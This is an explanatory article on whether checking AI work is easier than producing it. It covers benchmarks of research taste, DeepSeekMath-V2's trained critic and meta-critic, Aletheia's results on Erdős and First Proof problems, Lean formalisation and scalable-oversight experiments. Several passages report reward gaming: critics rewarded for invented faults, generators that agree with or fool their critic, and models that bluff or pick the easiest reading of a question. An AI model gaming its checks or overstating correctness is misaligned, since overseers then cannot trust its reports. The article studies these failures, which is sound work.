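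The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and cannot rank the others with confidence. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they do well on general tests of AI agents.

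Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which suggests it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

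Newer models do not seem to do better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is unavailable, scores decline over time and fall below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the labels. Scores below chance fit that explanation, since guessing would give a score of around 50%.

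A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures only how well models judge proposals. Showing a generation-verification gap would require scoring how well the same models write proposals on the same scale, which nobody has done.

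### Christiano and Wentworth

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how often checking is easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify alignment research done by AI. Christiano responded in a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought Yudkowsky's claim did not match experience of research and development, where checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in virtually every field.

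Wentworth disputed the general claim later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth argued that the intuition comes from problems in NP, such as solving equations and finding passwords. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples can't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

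The counterexample shows that the claim does not hold for every problem, but Christiano's claim was about the work people do in practice. A critic in practice also does not have to judge every program. If it cannot tell that a program will stop, it can reject the program and ask for a simpler one. Simpler programs are easy to write, so rejecting a good program by mistake does little harm. This defence fails when the good work is itself hard to follow, because the critic then rejects that work.

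Wentworth's everyday example, a portable air conditioner with a single hose, is harder to dismiss. It blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and are satisfied, without noticing the lost cooling. Christiano disputed how large the loss was, and the two still disagree about how often the checks people normally make miss a defect that matters.

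TASTE gives Wentworth some support, since experienced researchers who read the same proposals agreed little more often than chance before they talked. But the benchmark covers only what someone can judge from reading a proposal, while Christiano's claim also covers the checking researchers do by trying ideas out.

### What makes a check easier

Checking is easier when a concrete test can show whether an answer is right. Substitution shows whether 3 solves the equation, and adding up the weights shows whether a knapsack string is valid. For the medical images, a test often exists, but someone has to construct it, as Contrast does. The critic must then apply it correctly, and models given the relevant position were right only 57% of the time. For a research proposal, the closest thing to a test is carrying out the research.

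It also helps if errors are local, so that the critic can find a fault by examining one part of the work. The savings that Botta and colleagues calculate depend on the critic noticing a wrong digit as soon as it appears. Nie and colleagues' model separated valid from invalid proofs much better when it judged one suspected error at a time, as meta-verification in mathematics also does. A research proposal's weakness may not be in any single sentence. The proposal may ask an unimportant question, and a critic has to know the field to see that.

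Finally, checking an answer must take less work than answering the question again. The medical critics had no easier way to check, and they repeated most of their errors. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, but it can let through errors that recall avoids. For example, a model can accept both the old and new cures for Blue Striped Axzazari because it learned both and never learned that the old one was out of date.

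## DeepSeekMath-V2, a prover with a trained critic and meta-critic

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than equations but easier to check than research proposals. A quick substitution can't confirm that a proof is right, but a wrong proof usually has a fault in a particular step that a critic can point to. But Shao and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that models trained to reach correct final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious logical errors. In November 2025 they released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs, looks for faults in them and checks reports of faults.

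DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but nothing comparable exists for prose, so the group had to train a critic, starting from mathematicians' judgments. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

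### Full reward for an invented fault

The group collected 17,503 contest problems, favouring olympiads, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap got 0. The critic had to describe the faults it found and give its own score, which earned it

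score reward = 1 − |critic's score − experts' score|.

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by *a* − *b*, although *a* and *b* may be equal, and the experts score it 0. A critic that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, whether it identifies the division as the error or misses it and objects to a correct step instead. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a critic that invents a fault in a sound proof scores it below the experts' 1 and loses reward. But in a review loop, a generator that acts on the invented objection will rewrite the correct step and leave the division in place.

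Other models also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems, then tested eleven models as critics. When a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts', the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

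Another drawback of matching experts' scores is that experts miss errors too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a strict critic that rejects a proof if any one of several readings finds a fault. When the critic was GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, a manual review of proofs that it had rejected but human graders had passed found that most of its objections identified real, critical errors. A critic trained on such grades would lose reward for catching those errors.

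### Paying only for real faults

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade a set of the critic's analyses, then trained a meta-critic to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are false and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the critic's score for the proof doesn't fit the faults. An analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors, because the researchers told the meta-critic to judge only the objections.

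The critic's new reward multiplies three numbers:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-score.

The format reward is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. For the proof with the faulty division, which the experts scored 0, the other two terms are as follows.

| What the critic reports | Critic's score | Score reward | Meta-score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
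| The faulty division | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The faulty division and an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The meta-score removes the reward for inventing faults, but only the score reward penalises missing one. Multiplying the two also makes the critic more cautious about reporting small errors. Suppose it suspects one minor fault in an otherwise sound proof. Under the score reward alone, reporting the fault gives a higher expected reward if the fault is more likely than not to be real. With an accurate meta-score included, the fault must be more than two-thirds likely to be real, because a false report now earns nothing, while staying silent about a real minor fault still earns half the full reward.

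After this training, the average meta-score on proofs set aside for validation rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The meta-critic both measured that gain and supplied the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular meta-critic accepts. The group reports no expert grades for the improved analyses. The average also includes analyses that report no faults, which normally score 1, so 0.96 does not mean that the critic invented 4% of its faults.

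Ball (2025) gives a more direct figure in *CAPE*, which describes a method of training models to meet written requirements. Ball used the same product of rewards, and reports that critics invented faults 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. But Ball does not explain who counted the invented faults or on which outputs, so this is weak support.

Kong and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained the same model in two ways. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When they also rewarded sound reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted about as many valid proofs. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference is at most four or five proofs. Their meta-critic's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's. It compared each analysis with experts' notes on the same proof, so it could penalise a critic for missing a fault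 as well as for inventing one. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

### A generator that scores its own proof

The group next trained a generator, using the critic's scores as its reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even where the critic easily found faults. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

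reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × meta-score).

The critic supplies the proof score. The score reward now measures how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the critic's, and the meta-score measures whether the faults the generator reports are real. A reply in the wrong format gets no reward.

A correct proof with a correct self-assessment earns a reward of 1. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and identifies its real faults, and nothing if the generator scores it as correct. If the critic gives the proof 0.5, the generator earns 0.62 for giving the same score and identifying the weakness, but 0.50 for giving full marks. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing the proof's faults before it finishes.

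In practice, this rewards agreement with the critic. If the critic overlooks a fatal error and scores the proof 1, the generator earns 1 for claiming the proof is correct and only 0.76 for admitting the error. Generators can also learn to fool a critic. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that a model learned to do this by appending an unrelated problem it could already solve.

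Rewarding self-assessment may not be essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system that uses most of DeepSeek's reward design but sets the weight on self-assessment to zero. It still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. But they did not compare training with and without self-assessment, so its value remains unknown.

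### Labels from repeated critique

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and mathematicians needed more time to label new proofs for training the critic. Shao and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. The critic analyses the proof *n* times independently.
2. The meta-critic checks each analysis that reports faults *m* times. The analysis stands if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
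3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1. In all other cases, the group discards the proof or sends it to mathematicians.

The group does not give its values for *n*, *m* and *k*, so this example uses *n* = 10, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2 for illustration. Suppose six analyses find no problems, one reports a minor gap and scores the proof 0.5, and three report a fatal error and score it 0. The meta-critic checks each of the last four analyses five times. If it upholds two of the three that gave a 0, the label is 0. If it upholds only one of them, the proof gets no automatic label. If it upholds none of the four, the label is 1.

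The last two rounds of training used only these automatic labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels aligned well with expert judgment but give no figure.

Repeated analysis works well for errors that the critic sometimes notices. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of catching a fatal error, at least two of ten will catch it 85% of the time, and all ten will miss it only 3% of the time. But if the chance is 2%, all ten will miss it 82% of the time. If the meta-critic dismisses any false objections, the wrong proof gets a label of 1, and training on it teaches the critic to approve that kind of error. More meta-checks would not help, because no analysis has reported the error.

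### Reviewing a fault and finding one

The procedure relies on the claim that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues also claim that language models need fewer examples to learn to review faults, but they give no measurements for either claim.

Later work supports the claim for faults that a critic has already named. As the first section described, the model that Nie and colleagues used separated valid from invalid work far better when it judged one suspected error at a time. They also trained the agent that reviews suspected errors, and the benefit varied between benchmarks. With at most 5% of valid proofs wrongly rejected, training raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 70.4% to 89.6% on problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. The share rose only from 58.0% to 62.3% on a research-level set and fell slightly, from 84.7%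 to 83.2%, on another benchmark. The trained system caught hardly any more invalid research-level proofs when it was allowed to reject up to 10% of valid ones. In most of the invalid proofs it still missed, the agent that searches for errors had probably never named the decisive fault.

Rahman and colleagues found a small benefit from having a critic review its own report. One model checked a solution step by step, looked for mistakes in its check and merged the two into a corrected check. The researchers trained smaller critics on the results and tested how well they found the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, using an F1 score that is high only if a critic does well on both correct and incorrect solutions. Critics trained on the corrected checks scored 1.9 to 2.3 points higher than those trained on single checks.

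Taking a majority vote on each step across sixteen independent checks raised the score by 3.6 to 5.9 points. Adding the self-review after a vote on the overall verdict raised the score by 0.3 points for one type of critic and lowered it by 1.3 for another. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because it used sixteen checks, while the self-review took three passes of the model. The reviewing model also had to look for errors its first check had missed, which is harder than confirming reported ones.

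### Passing all 64 readings

On the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts by writing 64 proofs and analysing each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. For each of these analyses, it writes a revised proof and adds it to the pool. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 of its analyses, or for at most 16 rounds.

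DeepSeekMath-V2 uses one model to both write and check proofs. During search, the critic's objections go to the generator without review by a meta-critic, so the meta-critic contributes only through training, by making the critic less likely to invent objections.

Requiring 64 passes filters out errors that the critic catches only some of the time. If the readings were independent, a wrong proof that the critic passes half the time would have almost no chance of passing all 64. One that it passes 90% of the time would pass all 64 about once in 850 attempts, and one that it passes 99% of the time would do so more than half the time. The search also tests many proofs for each problem, so even a small chance of accepting each wrong proof can add up. Adding more readings eventually stops helping. When Nie and colleagues took more judgments from one model, the share of invalid proofs they could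 reject levelled off.

### Expert grades and the critic's own grades

Mathematicians graded the contest proofs that the search had ranked highest. Their marks were unofficial but did not depend on the critic. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, it solved eleven of twelve problems and made minor errors on the other, scoring 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

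DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, using the benchmark's guidelines. The model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. DeepSeek built the same techniques into a general-purpose model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 IMO and the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad.

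Other results in the paper depend on the critic's scores. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, but the scores were majority votes by the critic it had trained against. The critic's scores are also the evidence that proofs of 31 olympiad shortlist problems improved over up to seven rounds of self-revision, and the only evidence that the generator could pick out its own best proofs. The generator had been rewarded for agreeing with this critic, so it would probably have appeared to judge its proofs well even where both were wrong.

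Model graders can be much more generous than experts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on another NVIDIA model, compares the two on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. Experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the general-purpose model that uses DeepSeekMath-V2's techniques, gave it 73.8% when averaged over 64 gradings, and 57.7% when the gradings were combined in a stricter way.

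### How many wrong proofs get through

Shao and colleagues do not report how often their critic accepts a wrong proof, either in one reading or across 64. They report that the solved contest problems had proofs that passed all 64 readings, and that on the unsolved ones the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. That is encouraging, but only four of the 24 contest problems went unsolved, too few to estimate the rate of false acceptance.

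The rate could be substantial, since judging an olympiad proof without a reference solution is hard for models. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-ProofBench, tested models as graders, showing them only the problem and the proof. The best grader was off by an average of 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. A model that writes proofs well may still check them poorly. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for two-thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted.

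Moshkov and colleagues measured false acceptance for their own system. They used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as critics: the general release, a version trained on worked examples of proofs and critiques, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Each evaluated the same 300 proofs eight times. The researchers oversampled difficult proofs with high scores, so the figures are useful for comparing rules but do not apply to proofs in general. A jury of three models from other companies determined which proofs were correct.

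| Critic | Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The system accepted a proof only if it passed all 16 readings, although this rule rejected four in five correct proofs. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, but a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted at the end. Allowing two failed readings would have raised the false acceptance rate from 1.1% to 17%.

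Even under the strictest rule, two of the 25 accepted proofs did not get full marks from the jury. One lost a point for a formality. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its answer. That proof had passed all 24 readings by the three versions, so no rule for counting their votes could have rejected it while accepting any other proof.

The jury can be wrong. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29. Its critics and the jury had each estimated about 32, and the whole difference came from two problems where both had scored the proofs too high. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based verification. Since the same jury decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, the true rate of false acceptance may be higher than 1.1%.

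## Aletheia and other AI reviewers of research mathematics

Contest problems have known solutions, usually a few pages long and built from school-level theorems. A research problem may have no proof within a model's reach, and only a handful of specialists may be able to judge an attempt. Google DeepMind built an agent for research problems and named it Aletheia, after the Greek goddess of truth. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

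### Three verdicts and the option to give up

Aletheia consists of a generator, a critic and a reviser, all running on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. The generator writes a solution in ordinary prose, and the critic returns one of three verdicts, which *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows in a flowchart. If the solution is correct, it becomes the final output. If it needs minor fixes, the reviser amends it and the critic reads it again. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts over. If the attempts run out before the critic approves a solution, Aletheia reports that it has none.

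Suppose a proof about all whole numbers works only for numbers above 1. The reviser can add the missing case and keep the rest. But if the proof depends on a false lemma, the generator has to find another route. The "minor fixes" verdict saves work, but if the critic mistakes a false lemma for a small gap, the reviser will keep revising a proof that cannot be repaired.

The researchers separated the critic from the generator because the model could find flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

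Giving up on some problems makes the remaining answers more reliable. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those. On a private set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Human experts graded the answers to both sets.

### 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In one week of December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 212 answers came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to mark.

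| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the answers the critic approved were mathematically wrong. The 50 misdirected answers failed in a different way. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses, and many technical terms in the problems have more than one valid meaning. When a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. A critic that reads the same ambiguous question is unlikely to notice this. Sometimes the problem statement itself was wrong. Problem 75 appears on the site exactly as Erdős published it, but he had misstated it.

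The graders did not always agree either. Four of five mathematicians accepted the original answer to problem 1051, and the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step by "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after debating it.

Of the 13 responses that answered the intended question, five pointed to solutions already in print, and four repeated published solutions that Aletheia had apparently found independently. The other four were new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. The team had counted nine new results before it finished searching the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. The experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

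To see what the loop contributed, the researchers ran Deep Think alone on the 13 problems Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think could solve.

### Why a good critic can approve mostly wrong proofs

The formula for residual error can also be written in terms of odds. With *t* and *f* as before, the shares of correct and wrong proofs that the critic passes,

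odds after approval = odds before × *t*/*f*,

where the odds are the number of correct proofs for each wrong one.

The Erdős paper does not report how many correct answers the critic rejected, so the following rates are only an illustration that fits the known totals. Suppose 70 of the 700 attempts were correct, and the critic approved 63 of them (90%) and 137 of the 630 wrong ones (22%). Then 31.5% of the approved answers are correct, and approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about four, from 1 to 9 to 63 to 137.

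If the same critic reviews 700 attempts at contest problems, 630 of them correct, it passes 567 correct attempts and 15 wrong ones, so 97% of what it approves is correct. That is close to the score Aletheia achieved on the contest problems it answered. In this example, the critic's approvals are more reliable because it sees fewer wrong proofs, not because it is better at contest problems.

Suppose a critic passes 90% of correct proofs. If only one attempt in ten is correct, the critic can pass no more than about 1% of wrong proofs if 90% of its approvals are to be right. If half the attempts are correct, it can pass 10% of wrong proofs and still reach 90%.

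Base rates are probably only part of the explanation. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be worse at spotting errors in other attempts at it, which would raise *f* on hard problems. The loop also gives a wrong proof several chances to pass. Even so, the critic saved the mathematicians from reading nearly 500 answers. They still had to read about 16 for each one that answered the intended question.

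The researchers say the model used in the Erdős run was substantially weaker than the one Google had in January 2026, so a later run would probably have started with a better chance of success.

### Ten questions from working mathematicians

In February 2026, eleven researchers published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own work whose answers had never appeared in print. They allowed about a week for anyone to try them. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, each on a different Gemini base model. Both offered solutions to the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four.

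Nine of the twelve solutions were correct, counting one that five of seven experts accepted. That is 75%, against 31.5% in the Erdős run, though the questions, models and grading all differed. Of the other three, one was based on a misreading of its question, one left too much unproved and one had a fatal error. DeepMind's headline result, that Aletheia solved six of the ten questions, counts the better of the two solutions to each question, which the researchers chose using their own expertise.

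The fatal error, in a solution to question 7, also got past an extra review. Before releasing anything, the researchers had Gemini read each solution as a journal referee would and call it correct, wrong or fixable. Gemini rejected one attempt at question 3, but it called the flawed proof fixable and revised it. The proof claims that if a symmetry of order two moves every point of a space, then a quantity called the Euler characteristic must be even. This requires the space to satisfy finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. The organisers describe this mistake in their comments on the problem.

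*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* explains why a model might miss the error in the proof. Counterexamples are hard to find online, and GPT-5.4 had trouble constructing a precise one. The proof also relies on a condition that specialists in the area assume by convention but that is not true in general. A reviewer could reject the proof for that reason and never find the real error. To test their reviewer on that error, the researchers stated the convention explicitly and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

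A second set of ten questions followed in June, and this time the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten questions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best single system's score as six or seven.

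Building a larger system around the model improved the proofs but cost much more. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per question, cost $117 for the whole set, while a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built on the same model cost $4,799. The referees often complained that solutions worked through routine steps in detail and passed over the hardest one. Several solutions to question 2 copied terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the question's author without citing it, although the academic teams' systems tried to check citations.

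### How many approvals are enough

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, accept a proof only if it passes five readings in a row. An optional meta-critic deletes false objections before the generator sees them. With each of three models, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. Huang and Yang did not measure their critic's error rates, but their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error and that a few more readings would very likely catch one it had missed.

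*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that rejects a proof if any reviewer finds a concrete fatal defect, however many others approve. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 398 theorems from recent computer science papers, accepts a proof with only two approvals out of three.

To compare the rules, suppose one proof in ten is correct and each reading by the critic passes 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. The critic's misses may be random, so that every wrong proof has a 20% chance of passing each reading. They may also be concentrated, as in the earlier example of the 300 wrong reports, so that a quarter of the wrong proofs pass 80% of the time and the rest never pass.

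| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct, random misses | Same share, concentrated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| Two approvals out of three | 97% | 51% | 33% |
| Five approvals in a row | 59% | 99.5% | 44% |
| No objection in sixteen readings | 19% | nearly 100% | 75% |

A majority vote is no better than a single reading when misses are concentrated in certain proofs, as with programs that vote on hard inputs. Stricter rules help, but they reject many correct proofs. The bottom row roughly represents Colosseum, which collects sixteen reviews at this stage. Colosseum should reject fewer correct proofs than the row suggests, because it does not count vague objections. It also sends rejected proofs back for revision, so the only harm from a false rejection may be extra computing time.

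Yang and colleagues use their rule to compare models, so wrongly rejected proofs are a problem for them too. One author checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since the same result would turn up about 6% of the time even if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong. The team also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge the same submissions. It accepted proofs of 103 theorems from one workflow, compared with 101 for the original judges, and 72 from another, compared with 84.

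A majority vote makes more sense when the critic is choosing between proofs. On 300 theorems, Colosseum produced one proof with each of two Gemini models, and each model alone solved about 55%. Lin and colleagues then had one model write eight critiques of the other's proof. If at least five critiques approved the proof, they submitted it, and otherwise they submitted the critic model's own. This raised the score to 71.0%, while always picking the better proof would have scored 77.3%. An automated grader with access to the original proofs graded the submissions.

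### What Lean guarantees

Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Lean also lets authors leave a gap with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, so readers must make sure that no gaps remain and that any added axioms are justified.

Lean almost never accepts a proof with faulty logic, no matter how rarely the generator is right or how many times it tries. This makes Lean a natural final layer after a language-model critic. It would have rejected all 137 flawed Erdős answers. But if whoever translated the questions into Lean had kept the wrong readings, it could have accepted the 50 misdirected answers, and then only 13 of the 63 accepted proofs would have answered the intended question.

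Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translation into Lean leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the claim becomes that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers, which is proved by *n* = 1 + (*n* − 1).

Feng and colleagues say they relied on prose in the Erdős run partly because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system limited to Lean has far fewer known results to build on. Lean proofs can also be hard to read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a human-checked explanation, written with much help from ChatGPT, of a Lean proof that an AI system had found. Liu considers this problem one of the minor ones solved by known methods.

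### Checking the translation

Comparing a formal statement with the original by hand takes expertise in both the subject and Lean. Yang and colleagues tried to automate part of this work for their 398 theorems. A model translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and two reviewing models compared the translation with the original and looked for statements that were trivially true. Only 221 statements passed, and the researchers still call them provisional.

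Agreement between two translations is good evidence only if they would not share a mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make shared mistakes rarer. They translated descriptions of what a program should do into SMT-LIB, a logical language that automatic solvers can read, so their figures may not carry over to Lean theorems.

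One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, a model's most common translation got eight votes but wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position existed. The correct translation got five, so a plurality vote would have chosen the wrong one.

Dai and colleagues instead cut ten sample translations into pieces and built two small languages from them. Both languages can express every sample, but they use differently structured formulas for the same meaning. The model translates the task into each language separately, and the system accepts a translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

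They then measured how often two wrong translations were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, using two languages lowered this rate from 25.23% to 21.88%. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, it fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. The reduction is modest, especially on the easier tasks, probably because both languages came from the same ten samples. Wrong acceptances still made up 38.9% of the method's failures.

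The method also accepted translations for far fewer tasks, about 30% of HumanEval+ and 9% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 73% and 49% for plurality voting. Many of the extra translations that voting accepted must have been wrong, since the initial samples contained a correct translation for only 39% and 13% of tasks.

When the two languages disagreed, the task was sometimes unclear. One task asks whether any rotation of one word appears inside another, but does not say what to do when the word being rotated is empty. In that case, most translations in one language answered yes and most in the other answered no. A similar warning about unclear wording would have been useful for the Erdős problems.

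### Research mathematics in late 2026

Aletheia's results date from the winter of 2025–26, an early stage that AI has since passed. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then simplified and checked the argument. Lin and colleagues also credit Colosseum with contributing to several new results in theoretical computer science, and cite ten further advances from OpenAI, each with a Lean certificate.

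On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a square table of numbers is calculated like the determinant, but without the minus signs. The theorem states that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs have Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean's checker still has to confirm that the formal statement defines the permanent and counts operations as complexity theorists do, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

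## Experiments on critiques of critiques and chains of overseers

Lean can confirm a proof that nobody has read, but most work has no such checker, so someone has to decide whether to trust it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable system. One proposal is to judge a critique of the work instead of the work itself and, if that is also too hard, a critique of the critique. Another is to use a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one.

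William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied the abilities that such schemes need in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also compared how well a model could produce answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what was wrong with a bad one. The results suggested that even large models may recognise a bad answer without naming a flaw that a person could check, so an overseer who relies on critiques would not learn of that flaw.

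### People judging other people's critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. In their example, a critique of a complicated proof has already picked out the key steps, so someone who judges the critique knows where to look.

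In the first experiment, people filled every role. Two people each answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A critic read both answers and then answered the question. At the next level, a judge read the two answers and two critiques of them, then answered it as well. The judge had a broader job than DeepSeek's meta-critic, which assessed only whether reported faults were real. A judge who found both critiques unconvincing could solve the question from scratch, so the experiment measures how much people gain from seeing others' work and gives only indirect evidence that they can tell a sound critique from an unsound one.

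The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They worked at every level and had up to 20 minutes per question. Each of the five tasks had 64 questions, mostly from Chinese national exams.

A judge of critiques adds a fifth piece of work to the four it relies on, so Wen and colleagues compared it with votes that also used five pieces, either five separate answers or two answers and three critiques of them.

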